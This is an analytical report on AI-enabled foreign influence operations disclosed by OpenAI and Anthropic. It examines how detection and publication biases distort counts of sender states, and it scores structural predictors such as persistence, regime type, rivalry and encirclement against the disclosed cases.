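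Most of the social media activity reached very few people. The main Stop News account on X had 172 followers in August 2025, and none of its posts had more than four retweets. No Bell's largest Facebook page had about 3,000 followers before Meta removed it. Many replies to the Nine—emdash Line posts, which smeared the Philippine president, came from the operators' own accounts. The French sites published thousands of articles but drew little visible response. In the Malaysian case, the dashboards showed millions of views for a senior official's account, but those figures come from a company that was selling views, and Anthropic could not verify them.

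The operation did somewhat better on Telegram. According to OpenAI, the International Burke Institute's operators in Russia made logos for a dozen channels aimed at Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Turkey, and the operation's channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. Twelve channels of that size would have 120,000 to 240,000 subscriptions, though an unknown number would be duplicates or belong to bots or Russians.

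The rating for the Iranian institutions provides little information about foreign audiences. The operators worked in six languages and planned for 20, but the distribution Anthropic described most fully was on more than 100 channels on domestic platforms in Iran. Anthropic's account of the Emirati case is also unclear about the audience. Anthropic wrote in its overview that a speaker delivered the ghost-written testimony in a live UN session, but wrote in the case study that it could not confirm whether any testimony reached its audience.

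Operators reached more people when they borrowed an existing audience, such as Radio Lengo Songo's listeners or Russian state media's viewers. No Bell's operator placed long articles in African news outlets under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, a scholar with a Norwegian doctorate who apparently does not exist, and OpenAI found his byline on 53 articles. In the Iranian case that OpenAI calls Bogus Bylines, seven fake journalists placed nearly 100 articles, and the output grew after the war between the United States and Iran began, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). One of the outlets had nearly two million Facebook followers, but Johnson reported that the articles often attracted few comments or reactions.

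Nimmo made the same point about the first cases in 2024. He told KQED that AI helps operators write more and translate better but does not solve their main problem, which is distribution. The Fish Food case from February 2026 is the closest thing to a test of this. Its operators generated batches of comments with ChatGPT and posted them from different accounts. Some comments got tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch got almost none. OpenAI concluded that the popularity of the posting accounts probably mattered more than the text. The case compares similar text from accounts of different sizes, although the comments were not assigned to accounts at random. Overall, these cases provide little evidence that AI has done much to raise the chance of success in the cost-benefit inequality.

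Dark Clark, the highest-rated case, used invented evidence when people were already anxious. In March 2026, Johnson reports, fact-checkers examined a TikTok video that falsely accused Ecuador's government of using shell companies to recruit citizens to fight for Ukraine. In May, during anti-government protests in Bolivia, the operators released a fake recording of a water company employee claiming that the government was about to cut off La Paz's water. The Bolivian government denied this, which suggests that some people had heard the clip. But OpenAI has no figure for how many believed it, and the denial may have spread the rumour further.

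## What the disclosures leave out

An operation reaches an AI developer's threat report only if the operator uses that company's model, someone at the company notices, the company works out roughly who the operator is, and it decides to publish. A forecaster who counts disclosures will record any other operation as not having happened. If half of the operations dropped out at each of these four steps, one in sixteen would be reported. The share that goes unreported almost certainly differs between states, which could distort a ranking of states more than uniform losses would.

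### Models that no developer watches

A company can investigate only the prompts that reach its own systems. Anyone can download an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters are public, and run it on private machines, where its developer can't see how it is used. A government can also turn to a domestic company that publishes no threat reports.

China is better placed to do this than Russia. *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (Hanhijärvi, 2026), written for Hybrid CoE, a Helsinki centre that advises EU and NATO states, compares the two countries using desk research and an expert workshop that ended in September 2025. China's strongest models were then three to six months behind American ones, and Chinese operators already had home-grown tools. Leaked documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy describe a system that tracks the opinions of individual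 social media users and generates messages tailored to them, in operations aimed at Taiwan and Hong Kong. According to CNN (2026), the documents also show that GoLaxy had profiled at least 117 members of the US Congress. The public knows about GoLaxy because of the leak, and the company is not named in any of the 22 disclosed operations tabulated earlier.

Russia has its own AI models, from Sberbank and Yandex, but sanctions and shortages of chips, money and talent hold its AI sector back. Hanhijärvi found that Russia-linked operators mostly use publicly available tools, including Western chatbots, and don't worry much about being seen.

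Russia has eight entries in the table and China has five. Part of that gap may be because Russian operators work more often where American companies can watch them. Chinese operators also use Western tools, which is why China has any entries, so the size of this effect is unknown. Hanhijärvi expects China to keep improving its domestic tools. If she is right, disclosed Chinese cases could fall while Chinese operations increase. Russian operators could also disappear from view fairly easily by switching to downloaded models.

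Social media platforms can still catch the fake accounts that spread this material. But a platform usually can't tell whether a model wrote a post, or which one. The operation is then recorded as an influence operation, but not as an AI-enabled one.

### Noticing, with less help from Washington

Outside tips help developers find the few operators among a very large number of ordinary users. Anthropic's investigation of the radio station in Bangui started with a tip. The US government used to be a major source of them. The FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, a team of about 30 people, told Facebook and Twitter what foreign spies were doing on their platforms.

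CNN reported that Attorney General Pam Bondi dissolved the task force in February 2025. That April, the State Department closed its Global Engagement Center, which countered foreign propaganda, after Congress let the center's funding expire. In August 2025 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence announced the closure of its Foreign Malign Influence Center. By then the office had cut more than 500 staff, about 30% of its workforce, and it has since divided many of the center's duties among other offices, according to the Brennan Center, a policy institute.

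The administration says these programmes censored Americans and interfered in domestic elections. The intelligence office called its center redundant, and the FBI told CNN it still pursues foreign influence cases. But DiMolfetta reported in *Trump admin's retreat from foreign-influence fight is weakening US defenses, sources say* (2026) that states and companies were getting less federal help before the November 2026 midterms. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which tried to educate the public about foreign disinformation in 2024, would be largely absent on election day in 2026, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

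OpenAI and Anthropic still published several threat reports in 2026 despite these cuts. The cuts probably matter more for attribution, because governments can obtain evidence that companies can't. Before the 2024 election, for example, an FBI affidavit stated that a Russian company producing fake news had held strategy meetings with Kremlin officials. Darren Linvill, who studies influence campaigns at Clemson University, said only the FBI can do some of this work, according to iNFOnews.ca's *Dismantling of federal efforts to monitor election interference creates opening*.

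The FBI's team also focused on threats to Americans, so operations against the United States are the most likely to go undisclosed. A fall in disclosed operations against American voters after 2025 would not necessarily mean that foreign governments had lost interest.

### Contractors and shared origins

A company that finds an operation may still be unable to connect it to a government. China and Russia both work through companies, media outlets, influencers and other intermediaries, and Hanhijärvi points out that this complicates attribution. The disclosures give only an origin for ten of the 22 operations, and the clients of the French and Turkish companies are still unknown. A state that hires contractors will therefore appear less active than one that gives the same work to its own officials.

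Companies may also leave out cases that they can't attribute. Twitter's public archive, which ran from 2018 to 2022, included only manipulation that the company could "reliably" attribute to a government or state-linked actor. *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used 23 operations from that archive, with 84,262 accounts and about 120 million tweets, to study how states cooperate.

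Wang and colleagues had to drop one release of 5,350 accounts because Twitter had attributed it jointly to Egypt, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and they could not assign it to a single country. Their study of cooperation between states therefore lost a case in which three states may have been working together. They also merged Egypt's accounts with the Emirates' because people in both countries had managed much of the activity. Any count of directed pairs requires a similar choice about shared operations, and dropping them will undercount the activity of states that work with partners.

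Fulde-Hardy also notes that when Russian fake accounts join an American far-right community, investigators may struggle to separate the campaign from the people it targets. She compiled 81 foreign campaigns around 58 elections and referendums between 2014 and 2024, and warns that the underlying reports vary in how confident they are about who was responsible. What investigators report also depends on their access to data, their skill, and their political and economic support. All three could easily vary with the state behind the campaign, since an analyst who reads Russian and has a grant to study Russia will mostly find Russian operations.

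### Deciding to publish

Companies do not publish everything they find. Anthropic, for example, prefers to publish notable and novel cases, so a state that runs many routine networks may get less coverage than one that runs a single elaborate or unusual operation.

Companies also have good reasons to stay quiet. Leaked documents show that Russian disinformation contractors treat Western media attention as a measure of success, so reporting an operation that nobody noticed might help its operators. A company may also hold back to protect an investigation or to avoid trouble with a government whose market it needs, and outsiders can rarely tell which of these reasons applied.

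Some organizations stop publishing disclosures. Twitter issued its last report on state-linked operations shortly before Elon Musk bought the company in 2022, and he later laid off the team that investigated misinformation. That ended one of the best public records of influence operations just as generative AI was coming into wide use.

### Which countries Twitter and Meta acted on

For *Politics and Propaganda on Social Media*, Mugurtay, Duygu and Varol (2024) collected the state-linked takedowns that Twitter and Meta announced between 2018 and 2022 to see which countries the companies had acted against. Meta also reports commercial and other fake networks, so the researchers read its announcements one by one and kept those in which Meta described a link to a government, military, party or municipality. The dataset covers 48 countries and territories for Meta and 22 for Twitter. The table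 shows the main senders and several American allies and partners.

| Origin | Operations reported by Meta | Operations reported by Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 21 | 9 |
| Iran | 12 | 7 |
| Mexico | 8 | 1 |
| Myanmar | 8 | 0 |
| China | 4 | 6 |
| Spain | 2 | 2 |
| Saudi Arabia | 1 | 4 |
| Venezuela | 0 | 4 |
| United Arab Emirates | 0 | 1 |
| United States | 1 | 0 |
| France | 1 | 0 |
| Israel | 1 | 0 |
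| All 54 origins | 114 | 49 |

These counts include domestic campaigns. Meta described only 38 of its 116 announcements as foreign interference, so the table is a weaker guide to who interferes abroad than it seems. The results also depend heavily on the source. Venezuela is one of Twitter's most frequent origins but is missing from Meta's list, while Myanmar is near the top of Meta's list and missing from Twitter's.

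A state's count can miss networks run by contractors. The study counts none for the United Arab Emirates. Facebook removed Emirati accounts in August 2019, but it connected them to a marketing firm, and the study includes only networks that Meta linked to a state.

Mugurtay and colleagues then used logistic regression on 168 countries to model whether a company reported any state-linked network from a country during the period. The predictors were the country's V-Dem democracy score, political stability, income per person, population, and how similarly it votes to the United States at the United Nations. With the other predictors held constant, the coefficients imply that a country scoring 0.2 on democracy has about four times the odds of appearing in Meta's reports as a country scoring 0.8. For Twitter the ratio is about nine.

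They warn that this does not show that autocracies run more operations, because the data include only the operations the companies reported. The regression result reflects both how often a state runs operations and how often the companies find and report them.

They also checked for commercial and political favouritism. Neither company avoided naming large or rich countries, which would be the most valuable markets, and larger countries were more likely to appear in the disclosures. This is weak evidence against favouritism, because large countries have more agencies and parties that might run operations.

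Mugurtay and colleagues found that voting with the United States made no significant difference by itself. They reported that its interaction with democracy supports the idea that companies are more lenient toward autocracies that side with Washington, but their coefficients seem to show the opposite. In the Twitter model, voting with the United States raises the odds of a takedown for a country with a democracy score of 0.2 and lowers them for a country with a score of 0.8. Democracies friendly to Washington have the lowest odds. Companies may be lenient toward allies, or allies may run few operations. The evidence is also weak, because the result is significant only at the 10% level and few countries vote closely with the United States.

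### Covert campaigns by the United States and its allies

Western governments have run influence campaigns too. In August 2022 Facebook, Twitter and other platforms removed a pro-American campaign, and Meta later linked its part to people associated with the US military. This is presumably the one American entry in Meta's column. Twitter's column has no American entry, although Twitter removed accounts in the same campaign. Mugurtay and colleagues write that Twitter never acted against a Western democracy, but their table lists Spain twice. Wang and colleagues list Spain and Catalonia as separate origins in Twitter's archive, which probably explains the two entries.

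In December 2020, Meta also removed a network that it linked to people associated with the French military. The fake accounts mainly targeted the Central African Republic and Mali, and some of them argued with Russian fake accounts. In June 2024, Reuters reported that the US military had secretly used fake accounts during the pandemic to turn Filipinos against China's Sinovac vaccine. A forecaster could not have learned of that campaign from the platform counts in the table.

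All of these campaigns began before generative AI was in wide use. None of the 22 AI-enabled operations is attributed to the US government or any other Western government. The table does include an Israeli company, a French company and officials of the Emirates, a close American partner, so AI developers are willing to publish cases that embarrass US partners. But OpenAI and Anthropic are both American, and publishing a case against their own government is probably harder than publishing one against Russia's. An American agency could also run a model on its own systems, where no company investigator would see the prompts.

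The list of Western cases may be short because democracies run fewer covert campaigns. Questions from legislators, courts, and reporters like those at Reuters make exposure more damaging for them, and rich democracies can often act openly instead. A free press should also make a democracy's operations easier to find, in which case the list would be fairly complete.

This reply is partly convincing. If the United States and Russia had run equally many state-linked networks on Meta's platforms, Meta would have had to be 21 times better at finding and reporting the Russian ones. Some bias is likely, but a 21-fold bias is hard to believe. But the United States carried out more than two-thirds of the election interventions that Levin counted before 2001, and most of his cases were covert, so democratic institutions did not prevent secret interference then. The press argument also doesn't help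 much with recent operations, because exposures tend to come late.

Western governments probably run fewer AI-enabled influence operations than Russia does, but more than the zero on record. The data don't support a much narrower estimate.

### When "no" means "none found"

Machine-learning researchers call data of this kind positive-unlabelled. The positives are cases known to have happened. Everything else is unlabelled, a mixture of true noes and yeses that nobody has found. For a pair of states with features x, such as their regime types and rivalry, the chance of a disclosed operation is

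P(disclosed | x) = P(operation | x) × c(x)

where c(x) is the detection rate, the share of such operations that get through all four steps. If c is the same for every pair, disclosed cases are a thinned-out version of the real ones, and the ranking survives. If c depends on the sender, it does not.

In the invented example below, states A and B each run 40 AI-enabled operations a year. State A mostly uses American chatbots and assigns the work to its own officials. State B mostly uses domestic models and hires contractors.

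| Step | State A: share that passes | Operations left | State B: share that passes | Operations left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs an operation | | 40 | | 40 |
| Uses a monitored company's model | 80% | 32 | 25% | 10 |
| Company notices | 50% | 16 | 40% | 4 |
| Company attributes it to the state | 75% | 12 | 50% | 2 |
| Company publishes | 75% | 9 | 50% | 1 |

Anyone counting reports would conclude that A is nine times as active as B, though the two are equally active. If B tripled its operations to 120, it would have three disclosures and still appear a third as active as A.

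Chance can also hide all of B's operations in some years. If each of its 40 operations in a year has an independent 2.5% chance of disclosure, there is a 36% chance that none is disclosed (0.975 to the power of 40). B would then look like a state that doesn't interfere, and a correct forecast naming B would be scored as a false alarm.

The persistence baseline does well because states that appeared in last year's disclosures will probably appear again. Part of its accuracy comes from predicting where investigators look.

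Missing cases also distort precision. Suppose investigators find 30 pairs in a year, but the true number is 120. A perfect forecaster who names all 120 will get credit for only 30, for a measured precision of 25% and a measured recall of 100%. If the detection rate is uniform, measured recall is still a fair estimate, and dividing measured precision by the detection rate gives the true precision. Neither method works when the rate varies from state to state.

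### Estimating what is missing

The overlap between independent sources gives some idea of how much all of them have missed. Ecologists estimate fish populations this way, by marking and releasing one catch and then seeing what share of a second catch is marked. Meta named 48 origins and Twitter named 22, of which 16, or 73%, were also on Meta's list. If Twitter's list is a fair sample of all the origins, Meta found 73% of them, and the total is 48 × 22 / 16 = 66. Meta and Twitter named 54 between them, so about 12 would be on neither list.

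The estimate assumes that one company's discovery doesn't make the other's more likely. But both companies worked with outside researchers and could follow each other's announcements, which increases the overlap and makes 66 too low. Some states may have used only one platform, which would reduce the overlap and make the estimate too high. The method also does not cover states that use neither platform.

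The AI developers' lists are too short for this kind of estimate. OpenAI's entries in the table have four clear countries of origin (Russia, China, Iran and Israel), and Anthropic's have five (Russia, Iran, the Emirates, France and Turkey). Russia and Iran are on both lists, so the estimated total is 4 × 5 / 2 = 10 countries, compared with the seven listed. But Anthropic filed one Chinese case under surveillance, and moving it to the influence chapter would change the estimate to 4 × 6 / 3 = 8. Neither estimate is reliable yet, because a single editorial decision changes the result too much.

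Leaks offer a more direct way to estimate a detection rate. When internal documents from a contractor such as GoLaxy become public, researchers could list the operations they describe and check how many had already appeared in a threat report. If three out of twenty had, the detection rate for that contractor would be about 15%. Contractors exaggerate their work for clients, so researchers would have to confirm that each operation really ran. Companies could also run harmless test operations on their own systems and record how many their investigators catch. These tests would give a reliable measure of the noticing step only.

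Until such estimates exist, a forecast should give ranges. Dividing the disclosed count by the highest and lowest plausible detection rates gives rough bounds. If state A's detection rate is between 10% and 50%, its nine disclosures imply between 18 and 90 operations. If B's is between 1% and 20%, its single disclosure implies between 5 and 100. Both ranges contain the true figure of 40, and they overlap almost entirely, so the forecaster has no basis for ranking A above B.

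The estimate for a state with no disclosures is also a range, starting at zero. If investigators have a 10% chance of catching each operation, the state could run 28 a year and still have a one-in-twenty chance of no disclosures.

These ranges are too wide to give a definite list of states, but they show which comparisons the data can support. Russia would probably rank at or near the top under any plausible set of detection rates, while the order of China, Iran and the Emirates behind it probably depends on which rates are assumed.

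## Which states: the predictors compared with disclosed operations

No published model seems to test structural predictors on AI-enabled influence operations. The 22 disclosed cases are far too few to fit one, but they are enough for a tally. For each predictor, the tally takes a list of states that an analyst could have drawn up before 2022 and counts how many later turned out to be senders. It estimates no coefficients, and its results depend on a few coding choices that a reader may want to change.

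### The coding rules

The outcomes are the 22 operations that the two AI developers disclosed between May 2024 and October 2026. Each state counts once, however many operations it ran.

The strict count includes only Russia, China, Iran and the United Arab Emirates, the four states behind the six operations that met the strict test for a state link. The wide count adds any other country that a disclosure named as the single origin of an operation, which brings in Israel, France and Turkey for a total of seven. Trolling Stone, the campaign defending an alleged cult leader in Argentina, adds no country because OpenAI traced parts of it to Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay and thought other parts came from Argentina and Kazakhstan. The Iranian exiles add none either, since they have no known government behind them.

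The persistence list has the six governments that Martin and colleagues had identified by 2020 as sources of foreign influence operations: Russia, Iran, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, China and Egypt. The regime-type list comes from V-Dem, which classifies 87 of 179 countries as autocracies for 2020.

Scholars have catalogued strategic rivalries, which are pairs of states that treat each other as threatening competitors. A careful replication should use one of these catalogues. The tally uses a shorter list, compiled by hand, of 20 pairs that had an active military, territorial or nuclear dispute in 2021. It pairs the United States with Russia, China, Iran and North Korea; Russia with Ukraine and Georgia; China with Taiwan, India and Japan; Iran with Israel and Saudi Arabia; and North Korea with South Korea and Japan. The other seven pairs are India–Pakistan, Israel–Syria, Armenia–Azerbaijan,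 Greece–Turkey, Algeria–Morocco, Colombia–Venezuela and Egypt–Ethiopia. The 20 pairs include 25 states. The list was compiled in 2026, when the senders were already known, which probably makes rivalry look like a better predictor than it is.

The tally uses the alliance proxy for perceived encirclement. A state counts as encircled if the United States is one of its listed rivals and at least one of its neighbours, by land or across a shared sea, had a mutual defence treaty with the United States in 2021. Four states qualify: Russia (Poland, among others), China (Japan, South Korea and the Philippines), Iran (Turkey) and North Korea (South Korea).

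### Scores for the senders

A long list can include every sender but also too many other states to be useful, so the table combines precision and recall in an F1 score. This is twice the number of correctly named states, divided by the length of the list plus the number of actual senders. A perfect list scores 1. The persistence list names six states, including all four senders in the strict count, so its F1 score is 2 × 4 / (6 + 4) = 0.80.

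| Rule | States on the list | Right, strict (of 4) | Precision | Recall | F1, strict | Right, wide (of 7) | F1, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 6 | 4 | 67% | 100% | 0.80 | 4 | 0.62 |
| Autocracy | 87 | 4 | 5% | 100% | 0.09 | 5 | 0.11 |
| Rivalry | 25 | 3 | 12% | 75% | 0.21 | 5 | 0.31 |
| Encirclement | 4 | 3 | 75% | 75% | 0.75 | 3 | 0.55 |
| Persistence and encirclement | 3 | 3 | 100% | 75% | 0.86 | 3 | 0.60 |
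| Persistence and rivalry | 5 | 3 | 60% | 75% | 0.67 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Rivalry and autocracy | about 15 | 3 | 20% | 75% | 0.32 | 4 | 0.36 |
| Persistence or rivalry | 26 | 4 | 15% | 100% | 0.27 | 6 | 0.36 |

Persistence is the best single rule on both counts. Every state that a developer tied to an AI-enabled operation was running covert campaigns abroad before 2020. The rule's two false alarms, Saudi Arabia and Egypt, may be correct predictions, because a government that hid its online campaigns for six years could easily be hiding another.

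Regime type catches every strict sender, but it lists nearly half the world's countries. Narrowing the list to the 25 countries that V-Dem classed as closed autocracies does not help much. This keeps China and the Emirates but drops Russia and Iran, which hold elections, though not fully democratic ones, so precision is 8% and recall 50%. Combining regime type with persistence does not change the persistence list, since all six states on it are autocracies. Regime type does improve the rivalry list, by removing about ten democracies that did not turn up as strict senders.

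Rivalry has limited precision as a predictor because most rivalries have two sides, so a list of states in rivalries includes Ukraine along with Russia and Taiwan along with China. If only one side of each pair runs covert campaigns, precision can't get far above a half unless the same target has several hostile neighbours. Rivalry also misses the Emirates. Adding their dispute with Iran over three Gulf islands would correct the miss (4 of 26), but the disclosed campaign had nothing to do with Iran. Its main target was the Muslim Brotherhood, which is a movement and not a state, and it also gathered material against UN experts who had criticised the Emirates' conduct in Sudan.

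Encirclement does surprisingly well, with a precision of 75%, but all four of the United States' rivals on the hand-drawn list have American allies nearby, so the rule amounts to naming America's main adversaries. A proxy that counted only land borders with American treaty allies would drop China and leave Russia, Iran and North Korea, with a precision of 67% and a recall of 50%. A neutral version, which counted encirclement by any listed rival's allies, would also have to include at least Ukraine, Georgia, Armenia and Azerbaijan.

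One combination, the old senders that also count as encircled, beats persistence on the strict count. It selects Russia, China and Iran, with no false alarms and an F1 score of 0.86, against 0.80 for persistence. On the wide count it scores slightly lower than persistence (0.60 against 0.62), and one more state could reverse its lead on the strict count. If a developer disclosed a Saudi government campaign, persistence would rise to 0.91 and the combination would fall to 0.75. Persistence is nearly as sensitive to a single state. Adding Venezuela, the doubtful case in the older data, would lower its score to 0.73, just below that of encirclement.

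The older data's list of 18 governments that ran domestic campaigns is a poor predictor of strict senders. Only two of the 18, Russia and China, are strict senders, so the list has a precision of 11% and a recall of 50%.

### What undetected senders would do to the ranking

The tally makes it possible to ask how many hidden senders it would take to overturn each result.

Persistence's lead over regime type looks fairly safe even if some operations went undisclosed, but its lead over rivalry does not. Suppose that m more autocracies, none on the persistence list, ran AI-enabled operations that nobody disclosed. The persistence score would become 8 / (10 + m) and the autocracy score 2(4 + m) / (91 + m), so autocracy would overtake persistence at m = 14. The same calculation for rivalry, with the hidden senders drawn from its 25 states, gives a threshold of six. Fourteen hidden autocracies seems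 like a lot, but six hidden senders among states such as India, Pakistan, Azerbaijan and North Korea is plausible.

The evidence that regime type predicts which states become senders is also weak. All four disclosed senders are autocracies, but if senders were drawn at random from V-Dem's 179 countries, this would happen about 5% of the time. Four undisclosed democratic senders would remove the pattern, because autocracies would then make up half of all senders, close to their 49% share of all states.

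The encirclement rule's recall may be overstated, because the two developers are American and may look harder for operations by America's adversaries than for those by its friends. If there were three undisclosed senders on good terms with the United States, the rule's recall would fall from 75% to 43%.

### Firms with unknown clients

The persistence list covers 17 of the 22 operations. The five it misses are Israel's Stoic, the French and Turkish companies, Trolling Stone and the Iranian exiles. None has a known government behind it, and four involve firms or contractors working for clients.

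Private companies sold influence operations before generative AI. They took part in 45% of the foreign campaigns in the 2020 edition of the influence efforts data, and that figure excludes many campaigns with unidentified clients. Of the 22 AI-enabled operations, seven (32%) involve a company or look like the work of one. The two figures use different coding rules, but the comparison provides no evidence that AI has made companies more prominent.

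A forecast of which states will run influence operations loses little accuracy when the company involved works for its own government. In December 2019, Twitter removed 88,000 accounts run by Smaat, a Saudi marketing firm whose known clients included Coca-Cola, Toyota and several Saudi government departments. Smaat mixed brand promotion with posts denying Saudi responsibility for the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. An analyst monitoring Saudi Arabia would have had the right country. The same applies to the Chinese technology company that posted about American data centres, if OpenAI is right that it serves provincial governments.

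Forecasts fail when firms sell influence operations across borders. Anthropic notes that hiring a firm gives the client deniability and makes these operations available to people who can't or don't want to build their own. The Istanbul company, for example, marketed its Malaysian platform as a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem".

The location of past firms does not help much either. In 2019, according to Martin and colleagues, marketing firms behind influence campaigns had bases in Israel, Saudi Arabia, the Emirates, Egypt and Nigeria. The firms and contractors that worked for unknown clients in the AI cases were in Israel, France, Turkey and Pakistan. A forecast that repeated the 2019 list would have been right about Israel, wrong about the other four countries, and would have missed France, Turkey and Pakistan. Such a firm needs a few programmers, some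 fake accounts and a customer, and many countries have all three.

An operation that looks like state interference may have a paying client in another country. One user in the network around Rybar, a Russian Telegram and X brand, asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services for unnamed customers. The services included running social media accounts, a bilingual website of "investigative journalism" about Africa, paid articles in French-language media and a network of amplifiers. The same user edited a proposal for what appeared to be an election interference team in Africa and prepared ideas for the Democratic Republic of Congo and Madagascar, with a budget of up to $600,000 a year for the most ambitious project. OpenAI found no activity on the ground in Africa that matched the pitches. If a client had bought one, a tally of disclosed operations would still have listed Russia as the sender,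 although the motive might have been entirely local.

The usual predictors may recover some of their value when applied to the client instead of the vendor's home country. One example is S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, which Anthropic describes as apparently an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance vendor. Somebody working for it or on its behalf used Claude to sort social media users in Iran and the Gulf by location and political leaning, and to write briefings in the style of an Arabic-language government. Anthropic also found more than 255 synthetic accounts, apparently meant for later use, and thought the likely customers were in the Gulf. It classed the case as surveillance, so the tally leaves it out. But a forecast based on hostility between Gulf governments and Iran would have pointed towards the probable customers, while one based on Singapore's rivalries would not have helped.

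Many clients are not governments, though, and some are not foreign. Sombatpoonsiri (2026) used 78 interviews with industry insiders to explain why influence campaigns differ between Indonesia, the Philippines and Thailand. The differences followed from how elites compete in each country, particularly how far rulers use state institutions to suppress the opposition and what election campaigns are like. According to *Towards the Comparative Study of Domestic Influence Operations*, this is because political competition shapes what clients want, and because many influence campaigns belong to, or work alongside, politicians' official campaign teams.

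If that holds in Malaysia, the Istanbul company's client was probably Malaysian, in which case the operation was a domestic campaign with a foreign contractor and would not count in the tally. If the client of the French sites was Congolese, their articles for American readers would be an operation against the United States by the Democratic Republic of Congo, which only the autocracy list includes as a sender.

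A forecaster could estimate separately how likely someone is to want an operation in a given country and which firm they would hire. Demand depends on the country's elections, lawsuits, mining contracts and feuds, but the choice of firm is close to guesswork. If 20 countries have suitable firms and clients choose among them without a pattern, a forecaster who knew everything about the client would still have only a one-in-twenty chance of naming the country the operation will come from. Defenders lose little without this second estimate, since Malaysia's election officials, for example, need to know that someone may target the next election, and it hardly matters to them whether the software comes from Istanbul or Paris.

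### Whether cheap AI has brought in new senders

Swed and Giemza write in *Elections, AI, and Influence Campaigns* that AI has "democratized" influence operations. Russian troll farms needed hundreds of employees with language and media skills, while a few people can now direct AI agents that write, draw and reply around the clock. Swed and Giemza expect more influence campaigns, including small local ones.

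Their examples support the part about small actors better than the part about states. In Ghana's 2024 election, 171 fake accounts that used ChatGPT promoted one party and smeared the opposition leader, but they name no foreign sponsor for those accounts. The troll farm in the Philippines received money from Beijing, which was already on the persistence list. India, which they list among the foreign actors targeting diaspora communities in Canada's 2025 election, would be new, but they don't describe any use of AI in that case. They also don't describe any use of AI in the alleged influence campaign in Greenland that led Denmark to summon the American envoy in August 2025.

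Anthropic's overview also makes AI-assisted foreign interference look more widespread than it is. WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), an Associated Press story, repeated the company's list of where its nine cases originated: Russia, Iran, Turkey, the Gulf, South Asia, Africa and Europe. The South Asian case is the Bangladeshi with 29 Claude accounts, and the African one is the Kenyan marketer. Both cases are good evidence that one person can now run a campaign that used to take a team. But because both people targeted their own countries, the cases are not evidence of new states interfering abroad.

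The strict count includes no new state senders since 2023. Russia, China, Iran and the Emirates were all on the list by 2020. The wide count adds Israel, France and Turkey, but Israel was already home to Archimedes Group in 2019, and Meta had connected fake accounts to the French military in 2020. Only Turkey is new, and its case involves a private company whose client is unknown.

The older data contain six senders and the AI-era data four, but these counts aren't directly comparable because a larger sample tends to include more senders. The older data contain 69 campaigns with a named sender, while the four strict senders account for 17 AI-enabled operations. If 17 of the 69 older campaigns were drawn at random, Russia would certainly appear, Iran would appear 95% of the time, Saudi Arabia 69%, the Emirates 58%, China 43% and Egypt 25%. Such a draw would include 3.9 different senders on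 average, close to the AI-era figure of four. By this measure, the set of states has neither grown nor shrunk.

Within the group, however, Russia's share fell from 71% of the old campaigns to 47% of the 17 new operations, while China's rose from 3% to 29%. The six operations with the clearest link to a state come from four different senders, while six campaigns drawn at random from the old data would come from about 2.4 on average. AI may have helped the less active governments catch up. But Anthropic picks its most notable and novel cases, which favours variety, and China's share in the old data was probably too low. OpenAI's June 2025 report, which is not among the 22 cases, is consistent with the tally on newcomers. It describes Chinese activity, covert attempts potentially linked with Russia and Iran, and comment spam apparently from the Philippines, which would count as a new origin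 only if the spam's target was abroad.

Detection bias probably hides newcomers less than it hides China. A government without an AI industry is likely to start with a commercial chatbot, where the developer can see its prompts. A company would also have reason to publish a first case from Vietnam or Ethiopia because it would be novel. Newcomers can still avoid detection by hiring a firm or downloading a model, and a clumsy first attempt may be too small to notice. The absence of new states is therefore moderately good evidence that cheap AI has not yet widened the group of states running these operations, which fits the earlier argument that content was never the main cost.

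### Which countries the senders targeted

The disclosures name 26 sender-target pairs for the four strict senders: 20 for Russia, five for China and one for the Emirates (Sudan). They describe Iran's foreign audiences mostly by language, so no rule about Iran's targets can be scored. The count excludes Vietnam, a possible Chinese target.

The rivalry list works well for China. It contains the United States, Taiwan, Japan and India, all of which were targets except India. It misses two targets, Italy and the Philippines. Adding the Philippines, which has a dispute with China in the South China Sea, would make the rule right in four cases out of five. For Russia, the list contains only the United States, Ukraine and Georgia, so it could match at most three of 20 targets. A looser definition of Russia's rivals, covering every NATO member in 2021 plus Ukraine, Georgia and Moldova, does better.

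| Rule for Russia's targets | Countries on the list | Right (of 20) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed rivals | 3 | 2 | 67% | 10% |
| NATO members, Ukraine, Georgia and Moldova | 33 | 11 | 33% | 55% |
| Countries Russia had targeted by 2020 | 26 | 9 | 35% | 45% |
| All 189 possible targets | 189 | 20 | 11% | 100% |

Persistence has no clear advantage here. The loose rivalry rule and the old target list are both about three times as precise as guessing, and the difference between them depends on the least reliable row in the data, the May 2024 Russian operations whose targets were inferred. Without that row, Russia has 16 targets and both rules find seven of them, but the old target list is slightly more precise (27% against 21%).

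Neither rule explains the other half of Russia's activity. Nine of the 20 targets are in Africa and Latin America: South Africa, Ghana, Kenya, Angola, the Central African Republic, Argentina, Bolivia, Ecuador and Peru. Only South Africa and the Central African Republic were on the old list. In several of these countries, the operators' real opponent was Ukraine or the West.

The policy gap between government and opposition is harder to score. Bubeck and colleagues coded elections only up to 2012, and a fair test would need the same coding for every election since 2024 and every likely sender. The disclosures allow only a check on operations that clearly took sides, and three of those fit the predictor. Russian operators attacked President Maia Sandu of Moldova, whose pro-European party faced rivals friendlier to Moscow, and supported the government of the Central African Republic, which depends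 on Russian fighters. Chinese accounts smeared President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. of the Philippines, who has moved closer to Washington than his predecessor Rodrigo Duterte did.

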